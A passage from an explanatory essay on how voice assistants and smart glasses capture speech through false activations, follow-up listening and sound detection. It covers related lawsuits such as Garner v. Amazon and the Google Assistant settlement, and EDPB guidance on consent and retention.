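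The owner reported the same behaviour on three pairs from two generations and said it began after an update to the glasses' built-in software. A notification light inside the frame sometimes came on during normal conversation. Several other owners described similar activations. Keverenge had not reproduced the fault and found no evidence that it was widespread.

Meta replied the same day in two sentences, saying "This issue has been resolved" and telling people they could review and delete their voice logs in the settings. Keverenge had asked whether Meta already knew of the reports, whether a recent update could be responsible, and what happened to audio from unintended activations. Meta answered none of these questions. It also did not say how many people were affected or whether any reviewer had heard the recordings. Human review was a reasonable concern because, earlier in the year, contractors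 who reviewed data from the glasses had reported seeing people in bathrooms.

Before the reply, Meta's support staff had advised the owner to turn off microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). The owner objected that these steps would disable much of the product without explaining the problem. Disabling updates might also have blocked a fix.

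TechRadar's *Some Ray-Ban Meta users are fuming* reported on October 14 that turning off voice activation seemed to stop the recordings. This suggests that the fault was in the voice-activation software, but doesn't show which part. An update could have lowered the detector's threshold, causing more ordinary false activations. Or it could have made the glasses ignore the owner's setting and treat speech as a request without any wake phrase. The second explanation would be worse, because the published error rates for wake words measure how often a detector mistakes one sound for another and don't cover software that bypasses the detector.

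In the Portland case, the gate opened because a component misinterpreted speech. If the glasses did not follow the setting, an update from the maker removed part of the gate, and a small light was the only sign of this on the glasses. The log revealed the fault by showing the owner which conversations Meta's software had recorded and transcribed. The other people in those conversations had no account where they could check.

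### Seventeen hundred files for the wrong customer

A recording can also reach a stranger long after the device made it. In 2018 a man in Germany asked Amazon for a copy of the data it held on him, as the EU's data protection law entitled him to do. Two months later he received a 100-megabyte file, according to MIT Technology Review's *A man asked for his data from Amazon* (2018). It contained his own searches, but also Alexa recordings and transcripts, although he didn't own an Echo.

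heise online's *Amazon reveals private Alexa voice data files* puts the number of recordings at around 1,700, some of them from another customer's living room, bedroom and shower. The recipient told Amazon, which did not answer but deleted the files from its server. He had already saved them, and he passed them in confidence to the computer magazine c't. Its staff worked out whose they were from names and local weather forecasts in the recordings. They then told the speaker, who had heard nothing about it from Amazon.

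Amazon called it "an unfortunate case of human error and an isolated incident". The company said it had resolved the matter with both customers and contacted the authorities.

Most of the 1,700 recordings were probably genuine requests. If one in a hundred was a false activation, as later evidence about Alexa suggests, about 17 contained speech that nobody meant for the device. The genuine requests made this speech more revealing because they could help identify the speaker. For example, a stranger could connect a stray remark about heart medicine to a particular man if the other recordings included his name and a request for the weather in his town.

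### Transcripts that outlast the audio

What happens to speech captured by mistake depends on what the company keeps. In a letter to Senator Chris Coons, Amazon (2019) wrote that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them. According to the Alexa FAQ, retention now depends on the customer's settings. Amazon groups related requests into a "chat" and counts the retention period from the last request or interaction in it.

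| Customer's choice | Voice recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic deletion | Amazon keeps it until the customer deletes it | The same |
| Automatic deletion | Amazon deletes it after 3 or 18 months | The same |
| Saving no recordings | Amazon deletes it after processing the request | Amazon keeps it for 30 days, unless the customer deletes it sooner |

So even under the strictest setting, the text exists without the audio for a month. "I've stopped taking my heart medicine" is 37 bytes as text and about 64,000 as two seconds of audio. The text doesn't preserve the man's voice or tone, but it is much easier to search. Google says it offers a similar choice for Assistant activity, with automatic deletion after 3, 18 or 36 months.

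Deleting a recording has not always deleted its transcript. Amazon said in a 2019 letter that when a customer deleted Alexa audio, it removed the transcript from its primary storage systems but was still working to ensure that no copies remained in others. In a 2023 case that Amazon settled for $25 million, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had kept transcripts of deleted recordings in a form it could use for product development. The FTC also alleged that for at least a year 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings, many without needing them for their work. In March 2026, the judge in the Alexa lawsuit assumed, without deciding, that Amazon had kept transcripts after deletion requests. The letter is the strongest evidence of the three because Amazon had reason to play the problem down.

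Amazon now says that deletion covers both recordings and transcripts. Deletion does not remove copies that Amazon has separated from the customer's account, systems it has already trained on the data, or records of what Alexa did in response, such as a message it sent. If the Portland couple had deleted their recording, the employee would still have had his copy.

### What Alexa can bring up later

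Alexa stores facts about its users, and Amazon lists "information relevant to you" among the things it may keep after a customer deletes the recordings. If one of those facts came from the man's sentence, Alexa could use it months later when somebody asked for a low-salt recipe.

A false activation may or may not get that far. If the server rejects "Alex" as a wake word, there should be nothing to remember, but if the server accepts it, the software treats what follows as a request. "I've stopped taking the heart pills" isn't really a request, but an assistant built on a language model can reply to almost anything, and the exchange then looks like a conversation about the man's health.

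Follow Up Mode can also capture household speech by mistake, even when Alexa hasn't misheard a wake word. Amazon warns that Alexa may mistake conversation between people in the room for a follow-up request. In 2019 Amazon told Senator Coons that customers had to turn the mode on themselves, but that is no longer true for those who join Alexa+. If the man's partner deliberately sets a timer and he tells her about the medicine just after Alexa confirms it, his sentence could end up in the same chat as the timer.

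Information from this speech could then reach other companies. With Alexa+, Amazon may give relevant information from earlier conversations to the outside developers of skills, which are add-on services. In Amazon's example, a music service is told that a customer has talked about snorkelling gear and beaches, so that it can make a holiday playlist. Amazon decides what is relevant. Deleting the recording and transcript from Alexa's history does not delete what a developer has already stored.

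## What courts and regulators say about listening before activation

Suppose the man in the kitchen found a recording of his sentence about the heart medicine and sued. In the United States he would probably rely on the federal Wiretap Act, which bans private wiretapping and electronic eavesdropping, and on similar laws in his own state. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2020), from a lawsuit over Google Assistant, quotes the Act's main definitions. His case would mostly depend on four questions:

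1. Did anyone intercept what he said? The Act defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication by means of a device.
2. Did they do it intentionally? The Act does not cover accidents.
3. Could he expect privacy? The Act protects speech only if the speaker expects that nobody is intercepting it and has good reason to.
4. Did anyone consent? Under federal law the consent of one participant in a conversation is enough, unless the interceptor's purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. State laws can require more.

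A company might acquire the contents of a conversation, in the legal sense of "acquire", just by recording it, even if the assistant never has those contents in a form it can use.

### What Amazon had told its customers

Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington addressed most of these questions on March 31, 2026, in *Garner v. Amazon*, the lawsuit over Alexa recordings. Amazon had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. A claim that survives this stage may still fail later.

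The plaintiffs are either registrants, who set up their own Alexa device and accepted Amazon's terms, or non-registrants, who live with a device somebody else set up. In July 2025 the judge let the registrants sue on behalf of a nationwide class under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow. They had to show, among other things, that Amazon did something unfair or deceptive and that this injured their business or property.

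The plaintiffs lost on false activations and the pre-roll because Amazon had disclosed both. It explained false activations when customers registered a device, and its FAQ page had mentioned the pre-roll since 2014. The plaintiffs objected that customers never have to agree to an FAQ page, but the judge said agreement didn't matter because the test is the overall impression that the available information leaves on a reasonable consumer. A company could still deceive people by burying a fact where most buyers would miss it, but the judge found Amazon's page easy to reach and plainly written. Amazon also didn't have to publish how often false activations happen, because nothing it had told customers contradicted the true rate.

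The judge assumed that Amazon had misled people about two other matters: deletion, and how it kept, reviewed and used recordings from false activations during part of the period. But the plaintiffs failed to connect the deception to a loss. None of them had tried to delete anything, and no reviewer had heard their false activations. They also argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. The judge was willing to assume that this was an injury, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the statements they called misleading, so those statements could not have caused it.

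This leaves a customer who never reads the documents in a weak position. Amazon can defend itself with accurate statements the customer never saw, but the customer can't hold misleading statements against Amazon without having seen them. Each rule is reasonable by itself, since a company can't make people read its help pages and shouldn't pay for losses it didn't cause. Together, they can protect a company even when most of its customers don't know how its device works.

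The registrants have asked the judge to reinstate the class claim, arguing that the court ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon had disclosed accidental activations (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on May 15, according to Law360's running list of news on the case, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. The list showed no decision as of mid-June.

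### Who consented in a shared home

Registrants had already lost their wiretap claims, so the March order dealt mainly with people who had not registered a device. Amazon argued that its terms also bound those people.

Amazon argued that a spouse can accept the terms on someone's behalf. The argument succeeded against Michael McNealy, who had bought the family's first Alexa device with his wife, let her act for him in anything to do with electronic equipment, and asked her to set up particular functions. It failed against Lorlie Tesoriero, whose husband bought and set up their device. Amazon relied on her remark that she leaves technical things to him, but she had said this while describing who took the device out of its box, and the judge held that it did not prove she had authorised him to accept a contract for her.

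Amazon also cited a clause in which the registrant accepts the terms for "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". The judge rejected this argument too, because using an appliance somebody else bought does not make a person party to the buyer's contract, and the plaintiffs' right not to be secretly recorded comes from statute, not from Amazon's terms.

The remaining issue was implied consent. In 2002 the Washington Supreme Court held, in a case about email and online chat, that people consent to having their messages recorded when they use a system they know will record them. Judge Lasnik accepted the comparison between those messages and requests to Alexa, since the device can only carry out a request by recording it. He thought consent did not depend on whether the recording happened on the device or on Amazon's servers.

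He rejected the comparison for false activations, which capture a conversation "intended to be entirely within the household" between people who weren't using any technology to talk to each other. Amazon's published policies did not change this for Tesoriero, who never had to accept them. She had created a voice profile to help Alexa understand her accent and had chosen how it should address her, but neither fact proved she knew it might record other conversations.

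The plaintiff knew about false activations by the time she sued in 2021. She went on living with the device and using it, so the judge held that she had consented to any later ones. Under this rule, a woman who reads an article about false activations and leaves her husband's speaker plugged in may lose a claim over later recordings that she would have kept if she hadn't known. The rule also treats staying in the room as a choice, which it may not be if somebody else in the house wants the speaker there.

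| Plaintiff | Who registered the device | Wiretap claims that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Garner and Johnson | They did | None |
| McNealy (New Hampshire) | His wife, with his authority | None |
| Tesoriero (Washington) | Her husband, with no proven authority | State claim for false activations before the lawsuit; federal claim for false activations |
| Babani (Florida) | Somebody else | State claim; federal claim for false activations |
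| Watkins (Maryland) | Somebody else | State claim; federal claim for false activations |

If the man's adult daughter set up the speaker in his kitchen, his position would depend on whether he had authorised her to accept Amazon's terms for him and on how much he knew about false activations. If his partner registered the speaker, Amazon could argue that she had consented to the recording of any conversation she took part in, which would be enough under the federal rule that only one participant needs to consent. Amazon could make the same argument about Tesoriero's conversations with her husband, but it was not among the three arguments Amazon made about false activations under the federal Act, and the judge did not decide it.

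The judge didn't discuss guests in the order. By the order's reasoning, a guest who doesn't know about false activations has not consented to them. A guest who knows about them might have consented, but the judge relied partly on Tesoriero's continued use of the device, which a visitor may never use.

Another lawsuit concerns bystanders more directly. In March 2026, plaintiffs in California sued Meta, alleging that it sent recordings from its AI glasses to outside contractors for labelling. Fortune (2026) reported that an amended complaint of August 31 added people who never bought or wore the glasses but allege that the glasses recorded them without their knowledge. The allegations concern video as well as speech.

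### How much speech makes a conversation

Washington's statute also requires a "private conversation" and a device "designed to record or transmit" it. Amazon argued that it did not design Alexa to record speech meant for other people. The judge answered that Alexa is designed to record speech, and that accidentally recording the wrong speech doesn't exempt it from this part of the statute.

Amazon also argued that recordings from false activations are too short or garbled to count as conversations. The judge saw some merit in this, because Washington courts have excluded recordings that are mostly unintelligible noise, even if they contain a few words. But that doesn't describe every false activation, so someone would have to review each of Tesoriero's recordings. For example, "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills" takes only a couple of seconds to say but is clear, while a stray "medicine"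 at the start of a timer request probably isn't a conversation.

The need to examine each recording makes it hard for many people to sue together. The judge certified the registrants' class in 2025 but refused to certify one for non-registrants because they had no method for counting each person's unauthorised recordings, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). The surviving wiretap claims therefore belong to three individuals. Two of the state claims survived partly because Amazon had not separately analysed how Florida and Maryland law applied.

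The order also sorts recordings into requests and false activations, but some speech is neither, such as a quarrel in the background while someone asks for the weather. Tesoriero's Washington claim and all three federal claims cover only false activations, so they would not cover the quarrel or the pre-roll of a genuine request.

### When a company knows its device makes mistakes

Amazon's main defence under the federal Act was that it doesn't intend false activations. The judge pointed out that Amazon sold recording devices for people's homes knowing that about one recording in a hundred came from a false activation. He did not say whether this makes the recordings intentional. A jury, or a judge sitting as fact finder, will have to decide that case by case.

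The US District Court for the Northern District of California had considered the question in more detail in 2020, when Google made the same argument that false activations are by definition accidents. Judge Beth Labson Freeman replied that an interception may count as intentional if the company knows about the defect that causes it and does nothing. Three earlier cases supported this. A county in South Carolina knew that a recording system meant for jail staff might be picking up judges' conversations and never told them. In Georgia, there was evidence that a woman knew a faulty recording system would pick up the plaintiff and did not explain how to prevent it. In the third, Apple had allegedly let a fault that intercepted messages recur while charging customers $19 to fix it.

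The judge cautioned that failing to fix a known defect does not necessarily make an interception intentional, and that the law may tolerate a very small error rate, since people also mishear things. The device's error rate would therefore matter at trial.

For Amazon, the share of recordings that come from false activations seems more relevant than the far lower error rate per decision, because the company receives nothing when the device doesn't wake. But even one false activation in a hundred recordings may be as low as a company can reasonably get, and it is hard to call those recordings deliberate if nobody could have avoided them.

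What the company does after learning of a particular mistake also matters. Amazon can predict that a typical device will activate by mistake a couple of times next month, but not which conversations it will record. Once the server rejects "Alex" as a wake word, the software has identified a specific recording as a mistake. The plaintiffs in the Google case alleged that Google kept and used recordings after discovering that they were false activations, and the judge said this would support an inference of intent. That conduct would also matter under a separate part of the Act, which bans using or disclosing a communication while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it by unlawful interception.

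Google also relied on an exception for communication services acting in the ordinary course of business, but the judge doubted that it applied. False activations don't help transmit anyone's request, so Google would have to show that they are an unavoidable by-product of a working assistant. That again depends on evidence about the error rate.

The plaintiffs' privacy claims still failed at first. They had pointed to the 153 accidental recordings that VRT NWS heard, but none was known to contain their voices. Their descriptions of their conversations were too vague, and some of them used the assistant on phones, which people often carry in public. The judge said they could proceed without identifying a particular recording if they showed that they often had private conversations near the device and that false activations routinely occur. They amended the complaint, and in July 2021 the judge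 let the wiretapping claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Claims Trimmed in Google Assistant Proposed Privacy Class Action* (2021).

A conversation in a home kitchen should easily meet the privacy standard, unless everyone is expected to know by now that smart speakers sometimes activate by mistake. Whether the non-registrants in *Garner* should have known this before they sued is another question for trial. As false activations become better known, makers will find it easier to argue that nobody near a speaker can expect privacy.

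### Settlements and a new lawsuit

Google settled before any court decided whether its false activations were intentional. On October 13, 2026, Judge Freeman gave final approval to the $68 million settlement, in which Google denied wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 1.49 million people filed claims. After about $22.7 million in legal fees and $1 million in costs, an average of about $30 remains for each claimant.

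People who bought a Google device can expect payments of roughly $18 to $56, while people in the group for those recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. The amounts reflect how strong each group's case was. In 2022 the judge certified only a class of purchasers, for contract and unfair-competition claims, and declined to certify one for users recorded through false activations. Three years later, the court in *Garner* likewise certified a class for customers but none for the non-registrants' wiretap claims.

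Apple had reached a similar $95 million settlement over Siri in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The sums are evidence that the companies considered a trial risky or expensive. In its court papers, Google said it settled because of the risk, cost and uncertainty of litigation. A settlement creates no rule about what counts as interception, so future plaintiffs will have to argue the point again.

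On October 19, 2026, less than a week after the Google approval, a user of Meta's glasses filed *Subia v. Meta* in federal court in California. According to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*, he alleges that the glasses recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words. He wants to sue on behalf of other users too. Meta has said only that it resolved the issue its customers reported, and no court has ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

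Amazon's defence to the consumer claim in *Garner* may not work as well for Meta. Amazon could show that it had told customers a sound resembling the wake word might activate Alexa. If an update to the glasses overrode their owner's settings, a general warning about misheard wake words would not have disclosed that. To contest intent, Meta could point out that it dealt with the fault promptly once the press asked about it. But under the reasoning in the Google case, it would matter when Meta first knew about the fault, and Meta did not say when a reporter asked.

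### The European guidelines

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for handling personal data, whether or not it has told people what it does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to home assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). The guidelines interpret the law but do not find that any particular company broke it.

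Under the ePrivacy Directive, a company generally needs a user's consent before it stores information on the user's device or reads information already there, unless doing so is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a legal basis for whatever the company then does with the personal data.

A request for a timer fits the exception, so the company can process it without separate consent. Using the same recording to build a profile of the user requires consent, and the company must be able to tell who gave it. The EDPB therefore concludes that companies should use the data of people who haven't registered only to carry out their requests. If a guest asks for the weather, for example, the company can answer, but it shouldn't use the guest's voice to train its recogniser.

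The EDPB considers it "highly unlikely" that any exception applies to accidental activations. The activation itself does not count as consent either, because the GDPR requires consent to be an unambiguous indication of what the person wants. The guidelines mention that owners can change the wake word on some devices, so a visitor may say the new one without realising that it activates the device. The visitor has not consented in that case, even though the device detected the word correctly.

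If a company becomes aware that it has accidentally processed someone's data, it must check that it has a legal basis for each use and otherwise delete the data. Either automated or human review can trigger this duty. Amazon therefore seems to count as aware of the mistake when its server rejects "Alex", even if no employee knows. If the server makes the same mistake as the device, Amazon may not find out, and the recording can remain stored.

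The man's sentence would need stronger protection than most speech because it concerns his health. The GDPR generally prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. If the recogniser transcribed his sentence after a false activation, it is hard to see which exception the company could use.

The EDPB guidelines differ most clearly from *Garner* on retention. Judge Lasnik rejected the complaint that Amazon kept recordings indefinitely, because Amazon had disclosed that it would. The EDPB considers that keeping data until users ask for its deletion conflicts with the GDPR's limit on storage, even if the company discloses the practice. It says companies should keep data only as long as their purpose requires. The guidelines also consider people speaking in the background, which the *Garner* order does not, and recommend filtering out their voices where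 possible.

### Speech that stays in the buffer

None of these authorities holds that a company acquires speech that stays in the buffer until new sound overwrites it. Neither American judge had to decide the point. The 2020 order describes Google's buffer, but the plaintiffs in that case sued over false activations. The *Garner* plaintiffs complained about false activations and the pre-roll, both of which involve sound that had left the device.

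The statutes could be read either way on buffered audio. The federal definition covers "aural or other acquisition", so a human listener may not be necessary, and a buffer holds the full contents of a conversation for a few seconds. Washington's statute bans recording a private conversation with a device designed to record, and audio samples in memory could naturally be called a recording. But nobody at the company can ordinarily listen to the buffer, the software checks it only for the wake word, and the sound is soon gone. A court might well decide for these reasons that buffering is not an acquisition.

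The European guidelines describe an assistant in standby as "constantly listening", but note that it transmits nothing and uses the sound only to detect the wake word. They apply the ePrivacy rule on storing and reading information to the steps that begin when the user says the wake word, and do not mention the standby step before it. Their list of people whose data an assistant processes includes registered users, other users and accidental users, all of whom have activated it in some way, but not people whose speech only passes through the buffer.

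Still, the rule itself covers any storing of information on a user's device, and a buffer stores sound. If the rule applies, an owner who chose to use a wake word has arguably requested a service that needs a buffer, but a guest has not. The guidelines also say that regulators would need to reconsider how the directive applies if future assistants provided some of their service on the device.

If a court or regulator decided that buffering counts as acquisition, makers would lose the defence they rely on most. They can call a false activation a mistake, but not the buffer, which they design to take in everything said near the device, all day. They would have to show that everyone in the room had consented, or that an exception covered the buffer.

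## What processing on the device does and does not settle

Makers often answer worries about a live microphone by saying that the device processes the sound itself. That tells people where their speech is analysed, but not how much of it the software understands. A small wake-word detector and a full speech recogniser can both run on a kitchen speaker. If a man says he has stopped taking his heart medicine, the detector registers only that he did not say the wake word, while a recogniser would turn his sentence into text. In either case the maker could truthfully say that no sound left the house, but an assistant with the recogniser may know about the medicine even if the company does not.

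Sound can also leave the house without anyone learning anything from it, as when a company stores a recording that no software transcribes and no employee plays. It therefore helps to track where the sound goes separately from where the information in it goes.

### What the companies claim

Amazon, Apple and Google all say that their devices look for the wake word locally. They differ on what happens after activation.

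| Company | Looking for the wake word | Transcribing a request | Newest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | On the device, with a second check on its servers | On its servers | Alexa+, on its servers |
| Apple | On the device | On the device if the hardware can do it, otherwise on its servers | Siri AI, on the device and on its servers |
| Google | On the device | The device sends the request to its servers | Gemini for Home, which also sends requests to its servers |

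Apple (2025) made its claim about transcription in January, shortly after agreeing to settle the Siri lawsuit. It says the audio of a request stays on "capable devices" unless the user chooses to share it. According to Apple's privacy page, users can check in Siri Settings whether their device works this way. The switch for sharing audio is harder to find. On a MacBook, De Clark and colleagues found it under "Analytics & Improvements", outside the Siri menu.

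Apple's promise covers the audio of a request but not the transcript. Even if the phone recognises the speech itself and sends no audio, Apple can still receive the text, and it may keep transcripts for up to two years. Some requests don't need a server. When somebody asks Siri to read out unread messages, Apple says the contents stay on the device.

In June 2026 Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, a new version of Siri that can search a user's messages, emails and photos for an answer. Some of its models run on the device, and others run on servers through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that this system does not store personal data or make it accessible to Apple or anyone else, and that outside experts can verify this. If so, software on a company's servers could understand what somebody said without anyone at the company knowing what it was.

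The company that supplies a model need not receive the speech. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini. In their joint statement, published by Google (2026), they said Apple's AI features would still run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

The list of supported devices matters more for an assistant in a kitchen. Apple's June 2026 list includes recent iPhones, iPads, Macs and watches, but not its smart speaker, the HomePod.

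Gemini for Home relies on Google's servers once it activates. Google's privacy page for home devices says the company keeps a user's activity for up to 24 hours even with the Home History setting off. *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, also from Google, says that with Home History on, the company keeps the activity for 18 months by default and uses it to train AI models. Google also uses transcripts of accidental activations to make them less frequent. It does not train its models on the speech of guests it can't identify, though it stores transcripts of that speech temporarily.

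### When the sound stays and the facts leave

Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a small display with a speaker, has an optional feature called Sleep Sensing that can listen for coughing and snoring. Google says the sound never leaves the device and only "audio events" go to its servers.

Recording sound for an eight-hour night at 16,000 samples a second produces about 920 megabytes. If the person in bed coughs fifty times and the device uses eight bytes to report each cough, it sends Google 400 bytes. Those 400 bytes contain most of what a doctor would want from the recording. Chhaglani and colleagues warn that insurers could combine how often people cough with guesses about their age or sex to sort them into risk groups. Google says it does not use sleep data to personalise advertising.

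Sleep Sensing's events can also be about the wrong person. It may attribute a nearby person's cough to the person it is tracking. Google tells owners to get permission from people nearby before they turn the feature on.

Some Echo devices use ultrasound to detect whether anyone is near. Amazon says that they do this on the device and send no audio to the cloud. When the device detects somebody, however, it sends a signal to the cloud so that Alexa can, for example, turn on a light. Amazon can therefore learn that somebody is in the kitchen without receiving any sound from it.

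Another Amazon feature, Local Voice Control, lets some Echo devices switch lights and plugs on and off while the internet connection is down. The device uploads the recording of the request once the connection returns, so processing the request on the device only delays the upload.

Facts that the company never sees may still reach other devices. Siri AI searches an index entirely on the user's device, so if the man had texted his partner about the medicine, Siri could probably find the message without revealing it to Apple. But Apple's new Siri app also copies past conversations between a user's iPhone, iPad, Mac, watch and headset through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. If the man asked Siri about his medicine on his phone and the family's shared iPad used his account, the conversation could appear on the iPad. His daughter might then see it when he wanted to keep it from her, even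 if Apple never saw it.

### Amazon's withdrawn option

Amazon used to offer some customers an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", introduced in 2021. SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device* describes it as a way to opt out of sending recordings to the cloud, tied to a feature that processed requests on the device. PhoneArena's *Amazon finally makes your talks with Alexa completely private* reported at the launch that the option worked on the fourth-generation Echo and the Echo Show 10, which had a new Amazon chip for this processing. Amazon said it deleted the recordings once the device had processed them.

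The headline's "completely private" overstates the option, which was offered as a way to keep recordings at home. A device that turns speech into text can keep the recording and still send the text. Suppose the man had said "Alex, I've stopped taking the heart pills" and set off an Echo with the option on. Amazon would not have received his voice, his tone or the noise of the kitchen, but it would have received his words if the device sent a transcript to Alexa.

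The option may also have made false activations harder to catch. A device that processed the audio locally presumably could not use the second wake-word check on Amazon's servers, which caught about half of the errors in the tests by Schönherr and colleagues.

Amazon withdrew the option on March 28, 2025. By then it worked on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. PhoneArena listed the larger Echo instead of the Echo Dot. The option was available only in the United States, on devices set to English, and Amazon said fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used it.

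This is weak evidence that customers didn't want it. Most of them couldn't have turned it on, because they had a different device, lived in another country or used another language. The share of eligible customers who turned it on would be more informative.

Amazon told users in an email, quoted by BGR (2025), that it was adding "generative AI features that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". That explains why a language model has to run on Amazon's servers, but not fully why the sound has to go there, since a device could transcribe a request itself and send only the text. A newer assistant may use information in the sound that a transcript leaves out, such as who is speaking or how upset they are. Amazon may also have wanted to stop maintaining a separate system for so few people.

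Amazon moved anyone still using the option to the "Don't save recordings" setting. With that setting, Amazon still receives the audio and keeps the transcript for a month. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* points out that the setting also disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, and that the change affected people with no interest in Alexa+.

Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent*, counts the loss of personalisation as a second withdrawn privacy feature. She explains that the speaker records a command only after somebody wakes it, although her title could suggest that Echo devices had started sending Amazon all household speech. The change on March 28 therefore made the man's sentence, spoken twenty seconds before the wake word, no less safe.

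### Detectors for other sounds

Devices in standby can listen for more than a wake word. With a subscription, owners can set some Echo devices to listen for smoke and carbon monoxide alarms, and Google's speakers can listen for the same alarms and for breaking glass. An Echo can also start a routine, a set of automatic actions, when it hears coughing or snoring at times the owner has chosen. Amazon says these detectors work much like the one for the wake word, by matching acoustic patterns.

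Each detector lets the device collect another kind of information without anyone addressing it. Somebody seeks this information deliberately, by choosing the sound and turning the detector on, but it may be about someone else. On a Google speaker, the settings apply to the whole home, and each member of the household can choose only whether to get notifications, according to Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays*. A routine that responds to coughing can likewise give the person who set it up information about somebody else's health.

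The device also can't detect everything its owner wants to know about. Google warns that its speakers can't detect smoke, only the sound of an alarm. Google's *Troubleshoot sound detection for speakers and displays* explains that the speakers can also mistake a dropped plate for a broken window, or the beeping of a reversing lorry for a smoke alarm.

Better detectors would not remove this problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody in the house breaks a drinking glass once a month and a burglar breaks a window once in fifty years. A detector that recognised breaking glass perfectly would still send about 600 alerts caused by drinking glasses for every burglary. Its alerts would reliably show that glass had broken, but they would be very weak evidence that anyone was in danger.

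Features differ in whether they store or send the sound. Amazon says it neither stores nor sends any audio for routines that respond to coughs or snores. Its emergency service may store and send audio after the device detects one of the chosen sounds, and the owner can listen to it in an app. Google's speaker records the sound and saves the clip in the Google Home app.

A clip like this can reveal something unrelated to the sound that triggered it. If the man drops a glass as he tells his partner about the medicine, a Google speaker may mistake the noise for a broken window and save a recording that includes part of his sentence. His daughter, who set up the speaker, then gets a notification at work and plays the clip to check for a break-in. She can also tap "Listen live" and hear the kitchen for up to three minutes. The speaker announces that somebody is listening, so the couple can stop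 talking. All of this can happen without a wake word or sound-alike, and the daughter may learn about her father's health while trying to protect his house.

### Alerts that nobody had turned on

In early August 2020, a Reddit user set off a smoke detector while frying sausages, and Google sent a notification about the alarm to his phone. TechRadar's *Google Home might be listening to more than just wake words* quotes his reaction, "Pretty rad". Other people got alerts after breaking glassware or popping bubble wrap.

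The alerts were a feature of Nest Aware, a paid service that these users had not signed up for. Google told Threatpost that a recent software update had "inadvertently enabled" them on some Google Home, Home Mini and Home Max speakers. Google had since released a fix that turned off sound detection on devices without the service, according to Threatpost's *Google fixes mysterious audio recording blip in smart speakers*.

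The owners' speakers and microphones were the same as the week before, but the update changed what the software extracted from the sound, much as Dretske's account would predict. A speaker that had discarded the noise of breaking glass now recognised it. This could have happened without any speech leaving the house by mistake. Google's statement mentions only alerts, whereas Threatpost describes the devices as recording sounds.

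People noticed because the feature was designed to notify them. If the update had enabled a detector that counted coughs and sent no notifications, households would have had little reason to suspect it. An update can also break a promise about what a device does on standby in other ways, as the fault in Meta's glasses suggests.

### The seconds after an answer

After Gemini for Home answers a request, it keeps listening for follow-up questions for about 10 seconds if Continued Conversation is on, according to Google's help page. Gemini Live, a subscription mode for longer conversations, listens for up to 15 seconds after each reply.

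These windows could easily add up to more time than false activations do. The evidence in the Alexa lawsuit implies about 240 recordings a month for a typical device. If each request led to a 10-second window, the microphone would be open 40 minutes a month for follow-ups. Two or three false activations of about four seconds each come to roughly 10 seconds. The 40 minutes is a high estimate, because many requests are for music and Google's speakers don't reopen the microphone while music is playing. Much of the remaining time will be silent, but people often go back to their conversation as soon as the assistant has answered.

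Google says that if someone starts talking to another person, the assistant "will know your conversation is over" and close the microphone. To do this, it must analyse some of what they say. In April 2026, when Google brought the feature to Gemini for Home, it promised better detection of "side-talk". Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* describes the benefit as fewer accidental responses, which does not establish whether the software that identifies side-talk runs on the speaker or on Google's servers. Android Authority (2026) reported that a further update in June was meant to end conversations sooner and filter out more background speech.

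The same change also affects more people. On the older Google Assistant, each person turned Continued Conversation on for themselves, and it worked only for a voice the device recognised. On Gemini for Home, one administrator turns it on for everybody, including guests. Google asks the owner to make sure others in the home know the microphone stays on. If the daughter is the administrator, she can turn on follow-up listening in her father's kitchen without him knowing.

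On some Echo Show devices, which have screens and cameras, Amazon's Follow Up Mode also lets a person interrupt Alexa without saying the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen. Looking at a screen is a much weaker sign of wanting to talk to an assistant than saying its name. Someone may be reading a recipe on the screen and talking to their partner while Alexa reads out the next step. A person facing the screen can at least see when the device is ready for a follow-up and when it is recording audio to send to the cloud.

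### Assistants that need no wake word

Other features transcribe whole conversations without anyone having to address the assistant. Siri Recap, Apple's note-taking feature for its newest watches, does this on the wearer's iPhone and leaves the wearer with a written summary but no audio. If a friend mentions over lunch that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, that detail may stay in the summary after the audio is gone.

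Alexa's Call Captioning shows the words of a phone or video call on the screen for people who have trouble hearing. Calls between Alexa devices are normally encrypted from end to end, so Amazon's servers can't decrypt them. With captions on, the servers decrypt the call, transcribe it and encrypt it again. Amazon says it keeps neither the call nor any information about what people said. The person at the other end may not know that captions are on.

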